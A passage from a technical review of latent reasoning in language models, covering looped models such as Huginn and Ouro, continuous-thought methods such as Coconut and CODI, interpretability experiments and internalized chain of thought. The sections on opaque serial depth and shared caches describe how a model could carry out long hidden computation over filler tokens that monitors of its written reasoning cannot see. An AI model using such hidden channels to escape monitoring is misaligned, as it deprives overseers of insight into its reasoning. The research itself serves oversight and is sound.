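The first of these was Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in February 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two entry layers, four repeated layers and two exit layers, so 32 loops make 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code.

During training, the researchers drew the loop count at random for each batch so that the model would work at many depths. The count averaged 32, with occasional much higher draws. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops.

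Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, each loop made the hidden states of different tokens more alike, until the model computed the same state for every token. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Extra rescaling steps inside each layer and a lower learning rate solved the problem. Neither failure had appeared in small test models, where almost any set-up worked.

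The finished model improved as it ran more loops. The table shows its accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and SciQ has questions about scientific facts.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% | 91.5% |
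| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 93.5% |

Huginn's score on SciQ levelled off early, while its scores on the harder tests were still improving at 32 loops. It solved none of the GSM8K word problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. A version made by averaging weights from the end of training solved 38.6% with 64 loops.

On GSM8K, however, Huginn also wrote out its solutions. The loops improved each written step but did not replace it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps, and accuracy dropped far below this level. More loops did not make up the difference. The study also decoded the states inside the loops and found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

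Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model with the same eight layers, each run once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems, while Huginn at the same stage solved 9.0%. Loops therefore help a model of a given size, but they add so much computation that training Huginn took about as much arithmetic per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

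More loops seem to help Huginn make better use of the material in its prompt. On ARC-Challenge, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held only the question. With one solved example in the prompt it improved until about 20 loops, and with 25 or more examples until 32. When the researchers let the model stop as soon as another loop barely changed its prediction, it ran 3.5 more loops on average on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The loop count is therefore not a simple measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a question needs.

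### Ouro and the exit gate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues, from ByteDance and several universities, introduced Ouro in October 2025 in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's data. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers. It runs its whole stack of layers up to four times, and the text enters only on the first pass.

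The model can make a prediction after every loop, and a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that it should stop there. Suppose this probability is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after each of the next two. The total probability of having stopped is then 0.2 after one loop, 0.6 after two (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), and 0.8 after three. If the user sets a threshold of 0.7 for this total, the model stops after the third loop.

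Such a gate is hard to train because later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate shifts towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, until the gate always picks the last loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prevent this with a term in the training loss that rewards the gate for spreading its probabilities across loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop noticeably lowers the prediction error.

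The two Ouro models matched ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves memory more than computation, because a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. The versions that competed on hard mathematics and science had also been fine-tuned on reasoning examples, so their results do not show the effect of looping alone. In more informative experiments that isolated this effect, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining stored facts.

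### What one more loop is worth

A controlled comparison from July 2026 shows the same split between facts and reasoning. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch on the same 336 billion tokens. Three of them store 28 layers, and two of those three are looped, so they run through 112 layers in total. The fourth has 112 separate layers. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

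| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, each run once | 0.73 billion | 29.1% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 25.2% |
| 28 layers, all run four times (Ouro's layout) | 0.73 billion | 55.0% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 28.5% |
| 8 entry layers, 12 run eight times, 8 exit layers | 0.73 billion | 62.0% | 32.8% | 47.3% | 28.6% |
| 112 layers, each run once | 2.9 billion | 64.2% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 38.8% |

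The better looped model closes 94% of the gap between the small model and the large one on GSM8K, but only 25% on TriviaQA. Solving a word problem means applying similar operations repeatedly, which the same weights can do, but storing facts requires separate weights.

The looped model with entry and exit layers did not receive its input again on each loop. When Huang and colleagues changed this to match Huginn, the model's scores rose by 6.6 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks and by 4 to 5 points on two coding tests, but fell by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on GSM8K. Receiving the input again therefore helps most when the prompt contains detailed instructions or evidence. The complete Huginn design still beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks.

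Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the trade. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers of processing but repeated part of it one, two, four or eight times. They then fitted the prediction error *L* with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*(*N*_once + *r*^φ *N*_rec)^(−α) + *B* *D*^(−β),

where *N*_once counts the parameters that run once, *N*_rec those in the loop, *r* the number of loops and *D* the training tokens. The other letters are constants that the fit determines, and φ is the one of interest. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

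The fit gave φ = 0.46. Four loops are therefore equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, blocks, and eight loops to about 2.6, although they take as much arithmetic as four and eight blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. For the same computation, the looped models always predicted text worse than ordinary ones, and the gap widened with every increase in the loop count. The gap remained in a test with about twenty times more computation.

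The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. Sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, as Huginn does, lowered it to 0.38. Adding several parallel channels that carry information between loops raised it to 0.65.

These figures come from predicting text from educational web pages, which requires a lot of knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues note that in other comparisons with equal computation, looped models do worse than non-looped models at text prediction and factual recall but match or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. An exponent fitted on planning problems might well be higher.

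### More loops than in training

The theorem by He and colleagues about fixed numbers of passes also applies to looped models, so a model that always runs four loops will fail on a long enough serial problem. For planning, a looped model must therefore be able to run more loops on longer problems, eventually more than it ran in training.

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Ouro on GSM8K with increasing numbers of loops. Its accuracy peaked, then fell to 20.5% below the peak at eight loops.

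To find the cause, they trained a single layer, looped four times, to add four-digit numbers. The outcome depended on where the layer rescaled its numbers. If it rescaled only what went into each update, the state grew with every loop until it left the range the model could use. If it rescaled the whole state after each update, the state stayed bounded but settled on values that gave wrong answers. Entry and exit layers made little difference. Drawing the loop count at random during training, as Geiping and colleagues had done, considerably helped the model that rescaled only the input to each update.

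Their remedy, called STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on how much a small change in the state grows over one loop. If such changes shrink, the state tends to settle at a fixed point, where further loops no longer change it. Fine-tuning Ouro this way raised its peak on GSM8K by 4.0% and reduced the later decline to 8.3%, so loops past the peak did less harm but still did not help.

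Huginn is the better example of a model that can run for longer, since it improved up to 64 loops. But its training had already included runs of that length. The loop counts were drawn at random from a distribution with a long tail, and by the formula Geiping and colleagues used, roughly one draw in twenty would have been 64 or more.

Long loops also take a lot of memory to train, because the usual method stores the intermediate results of every loop and memory grows in proportion to the loop count. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) avoids this with Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer proposes an answer as a vector and a smaller network refines the vector until it reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing. The training signal comes from the fixed point alone, so memory stays constant however many steps the refinement takes. An Attractor Model with 770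 million parameters outperformed an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as many tokens. The same design also works for tiny recursive models that solve puzzles.

As training went on, the transformer's first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until the refining network could be removed at run time with little loss. At least in these models, a single pass could compute much of what the loop did once the weights had learned it.

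### One hop per loop

Benchmark scores can't show whether a loop carries out successive steps of a procedure or just behaves like a deeper stack of layers. Sesodia and colleagues tested this on a task similar to the map with the road to Holt. The model reads the links of a circular route through 16 points, listed in scrambled order, and has to name the point a given number of hops (up to 15) from a starting point. The researchers knew every intermediate point, so they could look for each one inside the network.

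One experiment compared a looped model, with four layers run eight times, against an ordinary model with 32 layers and eight times as many parameters. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task in all five attempts and the ordinary one in none, but at a lower learning rate the ordinary model succeeded in four attempts out of five. The looped model learned under a wider range of settings, which suggests that repeating the same weights makes a repetitive procedure easier to learn.

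The two models also solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each intermediate point from the hidden states. In the looped model, the points appeared one after another, at roughly one hop per loop. In the ordinary model, the classifiers could read nothing after the starting point for the first 25 layers, and then all the points of a four-hop route appeared within five layers. When a looped model had only four loops for eight hops, it fitted several hops into each loop.

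A point that can be read from the model's states might still play no part in its answer. To test this, the researchers copied states from one run into another partway through. The two runs had the same links but different starting points. In two of the three models, copying after the second loop or later always led the model to finish the walk of the run the states came from. In the third model, the copy had to come after the sixth loop.

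A stricter version of the test, which transferred the state from a run with different links, gave a weaker result. If the state held only the current point, the model should have continued from that point along its own links, but only one of five models did. In the other four, the state probably also held information about the original run's links, so the procedure was more complicated than following one link per loop.

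The walk was also hard to extend. On circles of 32 points, where going backwards is never a short cut for walks of up to 15 hops, the looped model mastered six hops in one attempt, one hop in another and none in the third. The ordinary model never got past one hop. Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether more loops at run time would lengthen the walk.

Following links is only part of planning. Tracing the road back from Holt requires only following links, because just one link leads into each town. If roads merged, the model would also have to keep several candidates or choose among them, which this experiment did not test.

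### Measuring hidden depth

A model that loops can do more serial work without having more layers, so its layer count no longer shows how much it can compute between words. To measure this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth. They describe a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points where it produces something people can read, normally tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through none of these points.

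The definition is based on the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they range from 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text hardly affects these figures, and doubling it adds only 8 for the smallest model.

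In an ordinary transformer, depth grows with the number of layers. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, it also grows with the number of tokens. In a model such as Coconut, it grows with the number of layers times the number of continuous thoughts, if nobody can read those thoughts.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published a variant of the measure with a stricter definition of readable. Tokens qualify only if the model first learned their meaning by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if training never passes gradients back through them as if they were continuous vectors. Reasoning that ordinary training has garbled still qualifies, because the measure is meant to be settled before training begins. Redwood also allows more complex elementary operations, so its figures aren't directly comparable to those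 for Gemma.

For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives the rough formula

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

where the width is the number of entries in a hidden state, the length is that of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. It found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Running the whole network *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*.

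Huginn, for example, has hidden states with 5,280 entries and was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, which gives a depth of 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81 per layer. With 32 loops, or 132 layers of processing, the total depth is about 10,700, well within the range of ordinary models. With 64 loops it is about 21,100, above that of every open model Redwood counted. A looped model is therefore much easier to deepen than an ordinary one, though not automatically deeper. Redwood argues that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace. It suspects that greater depth partly explains why the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

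### How unwritten work could build up across tokens

These estimates assume that the computation for each token starts from scratch. Whether this holds for a looped model depends on how the model stores the results that attention uses.

At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each position. Later positions use the keys to determine which earlier positions to read from, then retrieve the values. The model caches both to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, the fifth layer reads only the keys and values that the fifth layer stored for earlier positions. Information can therefore move forward in the text or up through the layers, but it can return to lower layers only as a written token, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out.

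A looped model usually stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the cache then grows with the loop count, which can rule out looped models on devices with little memory. Each loop also delays the output.

Geiping and colleagues limited the memory Huginn's cache needs by giving it a fixed number of slots and letting later loops overwrite earlier ones. With four slots, the fifth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. This did not lower the model's score on a conversation test, even though the model had not been trained with shared slots.

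Overwriting changes what the next token can read. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token with five slots. The first loop on a new token reads the first slot, which holds what the sixth loop stored for the previous token. That result includes five loops of work. The new token adds five more before its own sixth loop stores a result in the same slot, so the token after that can build on all ten. After a hundred tokens the chain could be about five hundred loops long, although no token ran more than ten. With ten slots this doesn't happen, because each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens.

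The written text need not contain any of this. The filler dots that Pfau and colleagues studied added no serial steps, but with a shared cache a model could carry out a long serial computation over a row of dots, as long as each dot gave it another token to work on. The opaque serial depth would then grow with the length of the output, much as it does for continuous thoughts, even if the model looped only a few times per token.

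Huginn can also pass its state more directly from one token to the next. It normally starts each token from random noise, but Geiping and colleagues tried starting from the previous token's final state. This cut the number of loops the model needed by one or two and linked the loops for all tokens into a single chain.

Neither experiment shows that Huginn used these routes for reasoning. It had trained without them, so it had no chance to learn to pass on partial results. A model trained with a shared cache might learn to do this, but the training would be slow. Each token's first loop would have to wait for a later loop of the previous token, so the model could not process all positions of a text at once. Coconut has the same drawback.

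## Whether the latent steps do the planning

A latent model can score well without planning in its latent steps. It may work out the answer while reading the question, so the vectors or loops that follow add little. Researchers call this a shortcut. Coconut's results on ProsQA were an early reason to suspect one, because a model given the same staged training without the vectors did almost as well.

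Models can also take shortcuts by using cues in the data. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that in graphs built the way ProsQA's are, the correct destination tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one, so a model could do well by counting links without tracing a route. They trained small transformers from scratch and tested them on pairs of problems that differed only in which destination had more incoming links. The difference had a large effect on models that answered directly or used pause tokens, and a much smaller one on models with continuous thoughts. Models that wrote out their steps ignored this cue but followed another, tending to start along the branch with few incoming links and many outgoing ones.

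Researchers look for shortcuts by removing the vectors, swapping them between problems, decoding them into words, or editing them and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Only editing comes close to showing that the vectors encode a plan.

### Removing the vectors

Removing a model's latent vectors tests whether it needs them for a task, but does not show what they contain. The result can also be misleading, because the model may find another way to the answer, or may fail only because it was never trained to answer without the vectors.

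In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama, each with six latent vectors, and then cut the latent phase short. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six. Models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of those steps before their answer settled. On GSM8K, the latent models did use their vectors, though the GPT-2 versions usually settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of them.

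Aswal and colleagues measured how removal affects accuracy. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA and GSM8K in four ways, one of which returned at random to other stages of Coconut's training.

| Training method | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut's stages with pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
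| Coconut with randomly mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's drop on GSM8K overstates what the vectors contribute. Without them it scored 7.7%, but Hao and colleagues had found that GPT-2 trained to answer directly scores 16.5%. Part of the drop therefore comes from testing the model in a situation it had not trained for. The model with mixed stages did better on GSM8K without its vectors. It kept returning to stages with written solutions during training, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps.

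Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after reasoning with vectors, so all three modes had the same training data. On the two logic tests, using vectors instead of answering directly did not change Coconut's score and changed CODI's by less than half a point. On GSM8K, only the GPT-2 version of CODI clearly gained from using vectors, by 5.9 points. The other three models did about as well, or slightly better, when they answered directly.

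So a model can depend on its latent vectors without them making it more accurate. The comparison may understate how well the vectors work, though. Coconut trailed written steps on GSM8K by 8.5 points when each mode had its own GPT-2 model, and by 19.2 points in the shared model. Combining three modes in one small network may have harmed the latent mode most.

### Swapping vectors between problems

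If the vectors contain the reasoning for a particular problem, a model given another problem's vectors should make mistakes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, then swapped the vectors for one MMLU question with those for another.

With LLaMA 3 8B, Coconut scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it. Swapping written steps cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. In the other three models, the swap cut accuracy by 38 to 50 points for written reasoning and by at most 3.4 points for Coconut.

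The vectors in this experiment clearly contained little that affected the answer, but this result was likely from the start because the models had learned to produce vectors on ProntoQA, where they are unnecessary, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. The result is weak evidence about tasks that need a chain of dependent steps.

### Decoding the vectors into words

Shen and colleagues found single intermediate results in CODI's vectors by reading off the most probable tokens. This kind of decoding can show that the vectors contain a result, but not that the model uses it.

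Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched latent vectors for whole solutions. In one GSM8K problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the task is to find the total time. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's vectors, the top token was 30 at the second position, 40 at the fifth and 70 at the end.

For every problem, a program searched the ten most probable tokens at each position for such sequences. It required each number to appear before any result that depended on it, but allowed numbers from the question as inputs. It found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Even with five tries, it found solutions borrowed from other problems of the same length only 2% to 8% of the time,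 so the top ten tokens did not match just any solution.

Longer solutions were harder to find. In an earlier version of the study, Dilgren and Wiegreffe reported finding solutions for 99% of the two-step problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, but only 38% of the five-step ones. For CODI, the share fell from 85% to 20%. The five-step figures come from only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, but the decline had begun at four steps.

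Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used a check that did not need a known solution. They changed a number in the question and tested whether the decoded result changed to the new correct value. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correctly answered problems if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The decoded numbers therefore change with the question as they would in a real calculation, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model's answer depends on them.

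Readable numbers do not by themselves show how a model got its answer. Aswal and colleagues found readable intermediate results even in models without continuous thoughts. Correct intermediate results appeared more often in a GPT-2 trained with pause tokens than in CODI, although CODI was 15 points more accurate on GSM8K.

### Changing the answer on purpose

Editing is a stronger test because researchers can predict its effect. Aswal and colleagues ran GPT-2 on one problem while copying in hidden states that the model had computed for a different problem. If the copied states held the solution, the output should have moved towards the other problem's answer.

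On ProsQA, copying the states at the thought positions had no effect, while copying those at the question's positions had a large effect. The model had evidently computed the answer while processing the question. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together changed the output of Coconut and CODI more than copying any other set of positions, even though the rest of the context still came from the first problem. Copying a single thought had only a small effect.

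This is good evidence that the vectors affect the output on arithmetic, but copying the whole set could transfer a finished answer as easily as the steps towards it. The case that the vectors hold intermediate steps rests on the copying results and the decoded solutions together. The vectors also changed from one latent step to the next on GSM8K, whereas on ProsQA each was nearly the same as the one before.

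A vector can affect a model's answer even when the model does not need it. Aswal and colleagues found the directions within each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. On ProsQA, erasing those directions left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that models use their vectors to varying degrees, so a yes-or-no description is inadequate.

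The most favourable reading comes from Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They worked with Coconut and CODI in models of three and eight billion parameters and concluded that the vectors encode transferable reasoning. A simple linear map could turn the vectors into approximations of the hidden states that the models had when writing the same steps. The interventions give weaker support:

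| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards a state that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written steps with those from another problem | 95.0% |

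Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without the latent vectors, and almost all stayed the same with vectors from another problem. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of latent replacements moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% of written-step replacements. But most of these shifts were too small to change its answer.

The two targeted edits show that changing the vectors can steer the model. They don't show that the vectors hold a plan, since an adjustment calculated to favour the correct answer could work on many parts of a network. Chang and colleagues also used edits of this general kind to improve accuracy without retraining, and each raised it by less than two percentage points. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 50.4% to 52.2%, is about two dozen of its 1,319 test problems.

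### Coconut's breadth-first search

In the GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues studied, the removal and copying tests contradict their claim that Coconut searches ProsQA's graphs breadth-first, with each thought holding several candidates at once. A model with pause tokens shows the same pattern. Aswal and colleagues reversed the pattern by mixing the training stages, although the model still fed its hidden states back.

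In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also tested three larger models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that removing the thoughts lowered scores by at most one point. They then decoded the thoughts directly. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the final answer was the leading candidate from the first thought on. In a model that wrote out its steps, the leading candidate was the next category on the route until the last step. Hao and colleagues had instead made Coconut continue in words after one or two thoughts, which may have prompted it to give the next category even though it already had the final one.

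Small models trained from scratch behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a simplified ProsQA and found that the intermediate thoughts contained both the correct next point and its wrong neighbours. Without the thoughts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because guessing between two candidates would give 50%. The models had learned to name the first point on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so they had probably not learned to name the last point with no thoughts.

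Their other experiments suggest why pretrained models behave differently. When they fed Pythia-1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, an equal blend of several word embeddings, its last layers settled on very few tokens. This tendency was absent in the same network with random weights and grew steadily during pretraining. Coconut feeds back the state from the last layer, where a pretrained model has learned to settle on one word.

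How much the thoughts help also depends on the shape of the network. With about 15 million parameters in each model, a two-layer network with wide hidden states scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a twelve-layer network with narrow hidden states scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without. This fits the theory of Zhu and colleagues, in which a thought needs enough width to hold every point the search has reached.

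Cheng and Zhang provide the most direct evidence of real search. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on 400,000 graph problems with three to six links between start and destination. The training data included answers but no worked solutions. In one version, the answer stage had access only to the six continuous thoughts, not the question, so everything needed for the answer had to pass through them.

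To test whether the thoughts traced the route in order, the researchers made pairs of maps that differed by a single swap. At a chosen distance from the start, they swapped the ends of two links, which made the other destination correct. They then copied one thought from the run on one map into the run on the other and let the model finish. If the model searches outwards from the start, copying an early thought should change its answer when the swap is near the start, and copying a later thought should change it when the swap is farther along.

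The model that answered from its thoughts alone showed this pattern. On problems with eight links and a change at the fourth, copying the most effective thought raised the share of answers that switched to the other destination by 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in a version that was closer to Coconut and could still see the question when it answered. The pause-token model did not show it.

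Cheng and Zhang also identified the parts of the network responsible by removing others until 8 of its 20 attention heads and processing blocks remained. On problems with 7 to 12 links, this reduced network chose the same destination as the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for eight parts picked at random. One attention head found the links that started at the points the search had reached and retrieved the endpoints of those links. A later block then added these endpoints to the next thought. This is close to the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues had constructed by hand.

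The model had six thoughts for problems of up to twelve links, so it sometimes had to advance more than one link per thought. It still did best of all the versions on problems longer than those in its training. The version trained to write its steps did worst, although it had again seen only shortest routes and no examples of search. These results come from tiny models on artificial graphs, and the models only had to identify which destination was reachable, not give a route to it.

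### Huginn's loops and Ouro's

The same question applies to looped models. Huginn was not trained on a particular puzzle, so nobody knows beforehand which intermediate states to look for. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used arithmetic problems with an obvious middle step. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working in order should reach 6 before 7. The study tracked how highly Huginn ranked the intermediate and final results as it looped, using 67 such problems that it had answered correctly.

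Both numbers rose quickly in the early loops, and the final answer was usually ahead. The two changed places around the sixth loop in most problems, and the study did not explain why. Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32 when it had to answer directly, and it did no better with up to 256.

The researchers got different readings depending on the tool and the layer. After the last layer of the repeated block, Huginn's ordinary output layer gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while its exit layers gave numbers from the same state. After the first layer of the block, the results were reversed.

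Cui and Ye (2026) also used Huginn's exit layers in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, and found something that looks more like deliberation. They gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions and read off its preferred answer after each of 30 loops. It often began undecided, then leaned towards one option, and in 32% of cases dropped that option for another. In 72% of those switches, the dropped option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. When all the wrong answers were implausible, the model settled sooner.

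The two studies are compatible, because Huginn can change its preferred option over successive loops without working through intermediate steps. Only 52% of the changes that Cui and Ye found ended at the correct answer. Cui and Ye also did not compare Huginn with an ordinary model, whose preferred option can also change from layer to layer.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, edited the states as well as reading them. Their tool estimates how a small change in a state would alter a later one, averaged over a thousand pieces of text. For Huginn, it let them read and change content only over a distance of about two loops. Content persisted across all 16 loops they tested, but the model kept recomputing it from the question instead of storing it.

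Ouro rebuilt its content in each of its four loops, so an edit lasted only if it covered all the remaining loops. When Ouro was asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the idea of Italy, which the question never names, was present in the middle of both the second and third loops. Identifying Italy is one intermediate step, but Wang and Reid also found it in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with no loops, so this step does not require looping.

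Their work also weakens the negative results on Huginn. Two of their own findings from a simple decoding method disappeared when they used a better one. In another test, erasing one direction in the hidden states seemed to have no effect, but erasing ten had an effect. Failing to find a middle step in 67 sums is therefore only modest evidence that it is absent.

### Where the disagreements come from

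Studies of Coconut and CODI disagree mostly because they test different tasks. A pretrained model can solve ProsQA and ProntoQA while reading the problem, and every study that removed the latent vectors on these tasks found them nearly useless. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-2 depends on the vectors, which contain the intermediate results, and copying them from one run to another changes the answer. The vectors in small Coconut and CODI models therefore likely carry a few steps of arithmetic. The evidence is strongest for two or three steps and weakens quickly beyond that.

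Chang and colleagues probably found much less dependence on the vectors because their largest models were about 65 times the size of GPT-2 and could do more of the computation in a single pass. The rest of the dispute about search comes down to whether training starts from a pretrained model. Small networks trained from scratch have learned to search a graph with continuous thoughts, but none of these studies shows a pretrained language model doing so.

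For looped models, the best evidence again comes from small networks trained on one task, such as Sesodia and colleagues' networks, which followed links around a circle. No study has shown that Huginn works through arithmetic in its loops. None of these tests covers *Latent-GRPO*, the method whose long latent chains matched written reasoning on competition mathematics.

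## Training written steps into the weights

Internalization, also called implicit chain of thought, teaches a model to solve problems in written steps and then removes those steps, so the model must answer directly with the layers it already has. Continuous thoughts and loops replace written steps with other computation at run time, but internalization adds none. If the model still succeeds, it can carry out a procedure it learned in words without using words.

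*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalization strictly. A procedure may call a network repeatedly, for example to write out a chain of thought before answering. New weights for the same network internalize the procedure if they give its output on every possible input in less time. The definition also covers game-playing programs that train the results of a long search into the network that guided it.

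The little direct evidence on planning comes from the map experiment by Xu and colleagues. Most other work uses arithmetic, where researchers can generate any number of worked solutions and check every answer.

### Teacher, emulator and student

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses three networks. A teacher learns to solve problems by writing out the steps. A student learns to answer from some of the teacher's hidden states, without seeing the steps. An emulator then learns to predict those hidden states from the question alone, so the emulator and student can answer without the teacher.

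The student receives one hidden state per layer. A teacher with 12 layers that writes 12 tokens produces 144 hidden states, and the student gets the 12 on the diagonal: the first layer's state at the first token, the second layer's at the second token, and so on. Each layer of the emulator therefore has to account for only one more written token than the layer below. For longer solutions, the method skips tokens at regular intervals. On products of two four-digit numbers, using the diagonal states gave 100% validation accuracy, compared with 29.9% for using every layer's state at the first token.

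Word problems were difficult because they have more than one correct written solution. To add 30 books and 25 books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that tries to match both will predict their average, which corresponds to neither. Deng and colleagues let the emulator choose among several candidate vectors, one for each token the teacher might have written. This raised validation accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

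In the last stage, the emulator and the student train together on answers alone. With the 24-layer version of GPT-2, this raised validation accuracy on GSM8K from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before this stage, the emulator's choices could be decoded into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards they could not, so the system had probably moved away from the procedure it started with.

The 12-layer GPT-2 solved 97% of four-digit products but only 10% of five-digit ones, while the 24-layer version solved 96% of each. Deng and colleagues suggested that the method needs enough layers for the intermediate calculations. But a simpler method soon got the 12-layer model to 95% on five-digit products, so the number of layers can't have been the only obstacle.

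### Deleting the steps a little at a time

Stepwise internalization is simpler and needs no teacher or emulator. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that wrote out its steps. They deleted the first few tokens from the training solutions, trained the model again, and repeated this until only the answer remained.

One example is 12 × 34. The model reads and writes each number with its lowest digit first, because carries move from lower digits to higher ones. The written steps are 12 × 4 = 48, which becomes 8 4, and 12 × 30 = 360, which becomes 0 6 3. Their sum, 408, is the answer and becomes 8 0 4.

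| Stage | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

From stage 2 on, the text no longer contains 48, so the model has to compute it internally and add it to 360 when it writes the answer. At stage 6 it does the whole calculation internally.

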